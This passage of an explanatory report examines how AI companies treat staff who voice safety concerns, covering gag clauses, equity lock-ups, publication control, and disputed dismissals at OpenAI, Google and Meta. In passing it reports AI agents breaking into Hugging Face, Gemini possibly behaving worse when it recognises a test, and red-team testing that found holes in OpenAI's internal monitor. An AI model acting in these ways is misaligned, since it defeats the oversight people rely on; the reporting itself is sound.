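| OpenAI | Said in 2024 it was removing them from standard exit papers; mutual ones remain | In tender offers, until the company lists |
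| Anthropic | Began removing them from standard agreements in June 2024; mutual ones remain | On the stock market, once lock-ups end |
| Meta | Went to arbitration to enforce one against a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams | On the stock market |
| Google and Microsoft | Little public information | On the stock market |
| xAI | Little public information | Through SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |

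When a company drops a non-disparagement clause, people can criticize it publicly, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement can still stop them from disclosing the facts behind their criticism. Ines, the invented researcher at Halden, could then say on a podcast that her employer was moving too fast. If she had signed a confidentiality agreement, she could not add that the software for catching sabotage missed one attempt in five, so her listeners would not learn whether she had good reason to worry.

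Unvested equity gives employees a reason to keep quiet even without a clause about criticism, because people who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested equity too. A researcher with a large instalment due to vest in a month has a strong incentive not to annoy anyone at the company before then.

Jacob Coxon avoided this at Anthropic by leaving before any of his stock vested. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably already owned their stock.

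Vested stock can also discourage criticism if the owner can't sell it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, holding about $700,000 in shares that he can't sell until the company goes public and a lock-up period ends (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). If people in his position persuade investors that the company is in trouble, their shares lose value before they can sell.

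The morning after he announced his departure, Ho still wrote on X that frontier AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell when they could. He did this even though he hoped to sell training data to those companies through a new business he was starting. His case shows that money tied up in a company doesn't silence everyone, although he was warning about its share price rather than the safety of its models. He suspected most of his former colleagues don't dwell on such questions.

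A stock-exchange listing should loosen this hold, but when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026, not everyone could sell at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the company's filing gave later dates on which more of the restricted shares might become eligible for resale. Two days after the listing, insiders still had billions of shares locked up, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The price had by then fallen from $111.50 at the start of trading to $88.30. Employees who cannot yet sell are exposed to such swings, and may not welcome a colleague's alarming interview before the lock-up ends.

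OpenAI staff will probably wait longer for a listing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company has filed confidentially, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that people now expected the listing next year. Until then, OpenAI will keep organising the share sales through which most of its staff can cash out.

Non-compete terms, which bar a former employee from working for a rival for a set period, can make it harder to resign. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all of them, but English courts will enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Where such a term applies, a safety researcher who quits on principle may have to wait months before joining another of the few companies that train frontier models.

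### Who decides what researchers publish

Employees can legitimately disclose inside facts in research papers, but only if their employer approves publication. If it refuses, the results stay confidential, and the author ordinarily can't publish them even after leaving. A company can therefore let its staff voice any opinion they like and still keep evidence from the public by controlling what they publish.

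The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its control over research publication in or before spring 2025. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to obtain several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, objected that the rules would stifle innovation.

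The reported motive was to stay ahead of competitors, which is different from hiding danger. Someone worried about an AI race might be glad if DeepMind kept a new training method to itself for six months. A delay does more harm when the paper describes how a current model misbehaves, because the company may have replaced that model by the time the paper appears. DeepMind's safety team has still published awkward results, including the finding that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises a test, but outsiders can't count the papers that vetting delayed or stopped.

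WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four people who said that OpenAI had pulled back from publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Gizmodo gives the example of data on the jobs that AI might replace. The same four people said that at least two members of the economic research team left partly for this reason. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

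Kwon answered Cunningham's concerns in an internal memo, arguing that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader in AI and take responsibility for outcomes. According to WIRED, the company replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

Cunningham's message is fairly good evidence, because he wrote it for people who knew the team's work and could have contradicted him. But he declined to comment to WIRED, the other sources were anonymous, and the published accounts don't identify a specific paper that OpenAI suppressed. OpenAI's answer doesn't settle the matter, since the company could hire more economists and study more subjects while still holding back results it disliked. To settle it, outsiders would need a list of the papers the team submitted for approval, with the decision on each and the reason.

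Most safety researchers don't count job losses as a catastrophic risk, and nobody in these accounts claimed that OpenAI had blocked a paper on model safety. But the company would have a similar commercial reason to hold one back. Cunningham now works at METR, where he can do research on AI without OpenAI's approval, though presumably he can't use the unpublished data he left behind.

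## Has OpenAI dismissed people for raising safety concerns?

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. The researchers deny mishandling it. OpenAI's dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 led to similar disputes. In each dispute, the public has little evidence beyond the conflicting accounts of the company and the people it dismissed.

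### From a leak to a letter

Korbak and Balesni both worked on *monitorability*, which is how reliably people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought. Korbak had helped find out why monitorability had dropped in Astra, OpenAI's newest family of models. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI to co-lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three had also helped start a cross-industry paper arguing that companies should keep their models' reasoning readable.

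The dispute unfolded over about eight weeks.

- On 1 September The Information published an article about security concerns over a secret technique behind Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports.
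- On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely "to kill all humans". A day later Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by warning against speeding towards AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes all three posts.
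- On 12 September Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
- During September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones.
- On 1 October the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals. OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company gave no names, but the newspaper soon did, citing anonymous sources.
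- On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI gave reporters an internal memo in reply.
- On 9 October OpenAI named the three itself, in a post on X that CBS News quotes. It repeated that they had broken clear policies.
- On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the inquiry had turned up chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

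In the memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken and how OpenAI protects employees who raise safety concerns, but the company answered neither question directly.

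### Korbak and METR

Korbak's work with METR concerned the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, but he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. By his account, which Forlini quotes, the company told him this aloud but never in writing. The head of safety told him that "they no longer trust me", and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

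His role is well documented, but it doesn't rule out a legitimate complaint. Someone whose job is to talk to an investigator can still disclose information the company had a right to withhold, or use a channel it had forbidden. The complaint, as Korbak relays it, was about how he communicated, not that he did. He says he got no further details.

Korbak and colleagues write in the letter that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that he made every effort to follow them "as they then stood". They don't say that he shared nothing sensitive, and their defence could be true even if he sent METR something that OpenAI wanted to keep confidential.

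OpenAI has never publicly confirmed Korbak's version. It told Fortune about a pattern of violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. However, the statement that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an evaluation group implies such sharing was part of the complaint.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says her case involved an executive's email, not outside groups. She says OpenAI told her that she had accessed the email. By her account, the company had given her that access to help with recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking which was which, and one day she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive "within minutes" and asked IT again to cut off her access.

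Dismissing her was remarkably harsh if that is the whole story, but it may not be. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared "board-level memo". The three call this a mistaken assumption and say OpenAI never raised it with them. They don't explain what the memo was or which of them the rumours concerned.

OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the email was its reason, though the word "accessing" in its statement of 1 October would fit that explanation. Wang's account is the easiest of the three to check, because IT requests and opened emails usually leave dated records. OpenAI holds those records and could show them to an independent reviewer without publishing any of the email.

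### Balesni and the rival companies

Balesni was trying to get competing AI companies to agree on commitments that would keep their models monitorable, which required him to talk to outsiders. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Free Press Journal quotes him as saying that he lost his job for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations".

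His job was bound to bring him close to the company's secrets, because he couldn't discuss which model designs make reasoning unreadable without discussing model designs, and competitors would like to know Astra's. He might have removed everything he thought sensitive and still left in something OpenAI wanted to protect. The letter names no executive or board member who approved of the work, and OpenAI hasn't said what he supposedly gave away.

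Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This is his inference, and he offers no document or remark by a manager to support it. OpenAI replied that it "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust".

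### The Signal chats

The Wall Street Journal reported the most specific evidence against the researchers. Its article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), describes the three as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders inspect them. OpenAI suspected them of giving Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, details of its model designs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the company's security team found some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him.

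Someone leaking secrets would want disappearing messages, but so would people who just dislike keeping old conversations on their phones, including many in AI safety. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can prove whether they contained secrets. OpenAI told the newspaper that Signal was not an approved app but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

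There may have been an ordinary reason to talk to Greenblatt. He became known for his work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. From 21 July to 11 August, Redwood and METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in an authorised pilot and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones that still mattered, but METR did not check this. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the Signal chats were related to this work.

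The newspaper put Signal in its headline, but OpenAI didn't mention it in its public statement of 9 October. The three didn't mention it in their letter either, although they otherwise answered the rumours at some length.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets that autumn. The dismissals came weeks after the arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI might have overreacted to a few deleted messages, or it might have been right to take them seriously.

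The three deny being The Information's source and say they don't know who was. They say the article hurt their own efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. This is a reasonable argument about motive, though OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly accused them of that leak.

Most of the remaining questions have answers in somebody's files.

| Open question | What would answer it | Who has it |
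|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak tell METR something he should have withheld? | His messages, and the policy in force on the day he sent them | OpenAI; METR has the messages |
| Did Wang report the email at once, and had she already asked to lose access? | IT requests and email logs | OpenAI |
| Did senior people approve of what Balesni shared? | His exchanges with managers and board members | OpenAI and the people concerned |
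| What did the Signal chats contain? | Surviving messages and Greenblatt's recollection | Greenblatt, the researchers, perhaps OpenAI |
| What is the "board-level memo"? | The memo and a record of who opened or shared it | OpenAI |

### After the letter

In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to embed outside safety auditors as it had promised, to keep its models monitorable, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with external safety groups. They did not threaten to sue or ask for reinstatement. Their modest demands make the letter a little more credible, although they still had reputations to defend and future employers to think of.

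OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. The three had worried that the company might use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow what auditors could see. On 23 October EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. How much those contracts ease the worry depends on whether they give assessors the employee-like access Altman promised or only what OpenAI prepares for them.

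The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was also examining safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry was broad, and the Washington Post reported it the day before the dismissals became public, so it isn't evidence that regulators found anything wrong with the dismissals.

Forlini describes a continuing debate inside the company about what happened. Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand" and said that she and the other two were not the first people to be pushed out of OpenAI in suspicious circumstances.

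### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from an interview he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. At the time, thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that the interview gives only one side of the story.

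By his account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He had declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter against the board.

The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures the world would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner admits sending it to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he had checked it for sensitive material, and that people at OpenAI shared safety ideas with outsiders this way all the time. When he pressed the company on what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

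He also says OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than given another warning.

More than a week after the interview, thezvi had seen no response from OpenAI. In July 2024, a company spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

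Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns, and he concedes that he shared a document. They disagree about whether the document was confidential and what a manager or lawyer told him in private. Neither has published the document as he sent it or any written record of the dismissal. Aschenbrenner gave the interview while promoting a long series of essays that argued, among other things, that AI companies' security was dangerously weak, and the story of the memo supported that argument.

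### Ryan Beiermeister, 2026

Beiermeister, a vice-president, led the team that writes OpenAI's rules for using its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She had told colleagues that it could harm users, that the company's defences against child-exploitation material weren't good enough, and that it couldn't reliably keep the adult content away from teenagers.

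OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised while working there.

Her objections, the allegation and her denial are public, but the evidence for the allegation and the name of whoever investigated it are not. OpenAI may have good reason to withhold these details, since publishing them could identify the colleague who complained. But withholding them would also protect a company that had used a weak complaint to get rid of an inconvenient executive.

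Her case differs from the others because her alleged offence was separate from her safety dissent. Aschenbrenner and the three researchers allegedly gave information to outsiders, and talking to outsiders was also how they did their safety work, so a single message could be both the work and the offence. Opposing adult mode is clearly different from discriminating against a colleague, so an investigator could decide whether the discrimination happened without having an opinion on adult mode.

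### Five ways to test a contested dismissal

A dismissal soon after someone speaks out naturally raises suspicion, and in September 2026 the gap was about three weeks. But if OpenAI began its inquiry right after the article of 1 September, it was already looking for a leaker when Balesni and Korbak wrote their posts. The date that matters is when the company began looking at these three in particular, which it hasn't disclosed. The months between Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal would suggest that the memo was not the cause, but he says he received a formal warning for it during that time. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister shortly before it planned to launch the feature she opposed, when opposition from someone in charge of product rules was most inconvenient, but her leave of absence makes the timing hard to interpret.

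It also helps to know whether the employer put its reasons in writing at the time, because written reasons are harder to change later. Korbak says he got nothing in writing. OpenAI's refusal to discuss personnel matters with reporters is ordinary caution, but privacy was no reason not to tell Korbak which rule he had broken. Aschenbrenner says he got specifics only when he asked for them. Beiermeister was at least told of a specific allegation that she could deny.

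OpenAI probably did not dismiss the three just for their public opinions, since hundreds of others who had signed the July petition kept their jobs. Korbak criticised his employer more bluntly than most, but his criticism was still mild compared with what Coxon said about the company.

It is harder to compare the three with people who shared information carelessly but weren't safety critics. A recruiter might have discussed unreleased models with a candidate over Signal, for example, or an executive might have told an investor too much. OpenAI's treatment of the three looks selective if it overlooked such conduct, and strict but fair if it dismissed those people too, but nobody outside the company knows how often it did either. Korbak and colleagues say that conduct considered normal in September had become grounds for dismissal by October, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner said much the same about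 sharing documents. These accounts, two years apart, make it more believable that OpenAI's staff have had looser habits than its written rules allow, but they don't show that the company enforces the rules only against critics.

A shifting explanation would also be a bad sign. OpenAI's public explanation of the 2026 dismissals barely changed between 1 and 9 October, but "mishandled sensitive information" is broad enough to cover METR, the email, the Signal chats or something nobody has mentioned. Korbak, Wang and Balesni each report a different reason. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because each could have broken a different rule, but it makes a single "pattern of misconduct" harder to picture. OpenAI has kept to one explanation in Beiermeister's case. Only Aschenbrenner's case involves a direct contradiction. He says OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned,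 while OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure. Unless someone misunderstood the conversation, one of those accounts is false.

OpenAI does worst on the test of independent review, which could settle much of this. Its inquiry into the three researchers was internal. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no sign that any outsider had tested either side's account, and no one has published an independent finding on the two earlier dismissals. The board's Safety and Security Committee, to which the three addressed their letter, could commission a review. To be useful, the reviewer would need to read the messages and the policies in force at the time, and to see how OpenAI had treated others who broke the same rules.

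OpenAI probably didn't dismiss the three researchers for saying that AI is dangerous, but it probably did dismiss at least some of them partly because of how they dealt with outside safety groups. Whether that counts as punishing safety dissent depends on whether OpenAI would have dismissed an enthusiastic product engineer for sharing the same information in the same way, and we can't tell that from the public record. If Aschenbrenner remembers the conversation correctly, his case has the most direct evidence of retaliation. In Beiermeister's case, the evidence is little more than the timing and two conflicting statements.

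### How a justified dismissal can still frighten people

Even if everything OpenAI says about the three is true, their former colleagues could become more cautious about raising concerns, because they can't see the evidence. They know that three people who worked on safety and talked to outsiders lost their jobs in the same week, and that the company won't say exactly what they did.

A small doubt about why a colleague was dismissed can be enough to deter someone from raising a concern, because they risk losing far more by speaking up than by staying silent. Ines, the researcher at Halden, wants to warn an outside evaluator about the flaw in the company's monitoring software. She holds $1 million in unvested equity. Before a colleague's dismissal, she thought there was a 1% chance that Halden would dismiss her for making the call, so the expected cost was $10,000. She still thinks the colleague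 was most likely guilty, but she now puts her own risk at 5%, which raises the expected cost to $50,000. She may well decide to let someone else call the evaluator, and her colleagues can make the same calculation.

An employee who doesn't know which rule a dismissed colleague broke has reason to be careful, even if she is certain the dismissal was fair. If Halden had announced that nobody may discuss model designs on Signal, Ines could delete the app and keep talking to evaluators by company email. When Halden says only that someone "mishandled sensitive information", she has to guess what is forbidden, and the safest choice is to avoid evaluators altogether. The demand to unlock a personal phone is another worry, because she may have sent private messages that broke no rule but that she wouldn't want her manager to read.

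In its memo, OpenAI reassured staff that they could express alarming opinions about AI, which they already knew. After 1 October, they instead needed to know whether they could answer a question from METR without asking a lawyer. OpenAI could have told them which channels and kinds of information were allowed without revealing anything about the three people it had dismissed.

The main witnesses to the chilling effect so far are the three researchers, who wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They presumably still have friends at the company, but they also have an interest in the claim. Outside evaluators are better placed to notice such an effect. METR will probably be the first to know if OpenAI's staff start taking a week to answer questions that used to take them an afternoon, or send every reply through the legal department.

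## How do Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI treat critics on their staff?

OpenAI's disputed dismissals were mostly about what employees had told outsiders. At Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the best-known disputes are more often about the company's products or contracts, such as an image generator, a virtual-reality headset or a military contract. Several of these disputes have little to do with AI, so they show only how the company treats critics in general.

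### Google: Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, covering bias, energy use and the difficulty of checking huge collections of training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google wouldn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

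Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of Google's standard for publication. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter supporting her. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had made some people doubt their place at Google, but he did not offer Gebru her job back.

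Mitchell searched her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. As in OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, the alleged offence is hard to separate from the dissent, because she was collecting evidence of how Google had treated a critic. She could have had a good reason to search and still have copied things she shouldn't have.

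### Google: protests over Israel

In April 2024, employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people within days and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The company said they had obstructed colleagues and blocked access to its offices. Some of those dismissed said they had not taken part in the sit-ins. If that is true, obstruction can't explain their dismissals.

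Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025) reports that a federal judge let a group of former employees sue Google for retaliation under Title VII, the US law against discrimination at work, but dismissed their claims under state law. She did not decide whether Google had retaliated, ruling that the federal claim needed more facts first.

An engineer who protested more quietly lost his job at Google DeepMind the following year. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, he used internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's sales to Israel's military. He also signed a petition asking Google to restore a pledge against AI weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in February 2025. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) adds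 that he helped organise the petition, and that meetings with human resources gave him the impression that Google actively discouraged such criticism. He handed out more flyers, and Google dismissed him. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports him, dates the dismissal to October 2025, while Computer Weekly dates it to September.

He has brought a claim in a British employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, discrimination based on belief, and harm suffered for whistleblowing. Google says his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it wouldn't dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively within its policies. It hasn't said publicly what he did wrong. If he did nothing beyond what he describes, this is the clearest case at Google of someone losing a job for speech alone. But nearly all the detail comes from him, his lawyers and his supporters.

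### Google: the Pentagon agreement

Staff pressure once worked at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company did not renew the contract (The Next Web, *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*). Google then published principles that included a ban on AI for weapons. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind staff, some 5% of the total, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts (Nover, *Deep conflict at DeepMind*). Less than a year later Google removed that ban.

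In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, expected his employer to give in and spent about two months trying to prevent it. He described this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, and at greater length in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

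Turner first posted in an internal discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he wrote to them privately to ask them to sign a petition. It was addressed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of its Gemini models, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could cope with losing a hundred engineers but not with losing Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

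In March Dean and 18 DeepMind employees, or 18 including him, put their names to a court brief in support of Anthropic. 

Turner says he brought in eight of them. The New York Times later reported that the signatures made some officials fear that Google might sign a military contract and then back out.

Turner also used his holiday to draft a 25-page proposal for terms that Google could offer the Pentagon. It ruled out targeting without human control and profiling of the general public, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would choose a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. Two seats would go to Google's cloud division, and any delay would be limited to ten days. Google could overrule the body, but would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Specialists in military and surveillance law gave him feedback, and one called the draft "actually pretty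 good".

On 1 April Turner sent his proposal to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither replied at first. One later passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed before the end of April. Turner learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 one night. Senior managers had assured him throughout March that the company would never accept such terms.

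More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to reject classified work, and over 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the letter openly. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed the agreement hours after the employees published the letter. A spokeswoman said at the time that Google was proud to support national security, and that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner objects that "should not" is not binding, but he credits Google with withdrawing from a separate drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

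Turner left on 9 June without another job. He had lobbied against a major contract and written uninvited to several chief executives, but neither of his accounts mentions a warning, a demotion or any other punishment. He was angry enough with Google that he would presumably have mentioned one. However, he never spoke to the press during the campaign, even off the record, and he avoided organising openly in large internal channels because he understood that Google disapproved of it. His treatment is good evidence that Google tolerates internal dissent over a contract, but it doesn't show how the company treats public dissent.

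The day after the signing, Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, told Business Insider under his own name that he was "incredibly ashamed". He was still at the company five months later, and resigned in October.

Turner and Kirsch both connect military work to the safety of AI itself. Turner argues that if Gemini ran in a classified data centre, no trained person would read its chain of thought, so nobody would notice if the model began to deceive its users. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces a BBC interview in which Kirsch said that Google's oversight was too weak both for military use and "to develop artificial superintelligence safely in the future".

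Others left over the deal too. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, said nobody inside the company was debating the deal and that he would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. Dean left in August, as Google announced that Hassabis would give up the chief executive's post to become DeepMind's chairman. Turner says no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) discusses Hassabis's move in the context of delayed models, departing researchers and staff anger over the deal.

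### Google: the lifetime clause and the union

Google DeepMind's employment terms got little public attention until Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October 2026. She had joined to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after news of the contract, by combining sick leave with holiday. When she quit, she gave the BBC an interview that her contract forbade. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life," she said.

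DeepMind's ban on criticism is in the employment contract, so researchers accept it before they know what there might be to criticise. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, could refuse to sign OpenAI's old exit papers. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Liguori looked into other frontier developers' contracts and found none so restrictive.

Staff challenged the clause in early November, and Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google also said it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees. If so, the lifetime term isn't enforced, but it can still deter people who don't know that. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the company was also considering changes to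 existing contracts, and she credits Liguori's campaign.

Liguori said her colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. Two current employees who spoke to the BBC withheld their names, one of them citing fear of retaliation. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against any retaliation. Kirsch's five months suggest that the fear may exceed the danger, at least for an established researcher, though what happened to the engineer with the flyers presumably suggests otherwise.

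Some Google DeepMind staff have turned to a union, which would let them object collectively. In May they asked Google to recognise two unions. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described this as a bid for the first union at a frontier AI lab. The widely reported 98% vote in favour was among people who already belonged to one of the unions. The staff's demands include an end to military uses of DeepMind's AI, the return of the weapons pledge and an independent ethics body. Organisers also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

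Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A union officer complained that management had left the talks to human resources as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on recognition, to clear the way for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Between 1,000 and 1,200 staff would be covered, depending on the account.

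Winning the ballot might not give employees a say over Google's Pentagon contracts. According to Steinhorn, Google's legal position is that a recognised union may bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. Steinhorn's sources, who support the union, describe management as "timid" about fighting them, and attribute this to bad publicity and the difficulty of replacing researchers.

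### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. This is the Meta case most directly about AI, but it is almost no evidence of how Meta treats critics, because the company presented it as a reorganisation and no public dispute with the team came before it.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on the dangers its virtual-reality products posed to children. They said company lawyers restricted what researchers could study and record. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few selected examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on youth safety and other social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. That figure doesn't disprove the allegations, because a company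 could approve 180 studies and still block the most damaging ones. AI safety researchers would face the same problem if lawyers decided which failures they could record.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a highly critical memoir in March 2025. Meta had dismissed her in 2017 for what it called poor performance and toxic behaviour, and her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. Meta took her to arbitration, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, though her publisher continued to sell it. The arbitrator based the order on the contract and did not rule on whether the book was true.

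She testified to the Senate a month later that, among other things, Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI. Meta called her testimony false. AI is a small part of what she alleges, but her case shows how far Meta will go to enforce such a clause. It acted nearly eight years after she left, and doing so gave the book a great deal of publicity.

Neither case involves a current employee. The best recent evidence about current staff is the July 2026 letter, but it would have been awkward to punish them for signing it because Meta's chief scientist had also signed.

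### Microsoft

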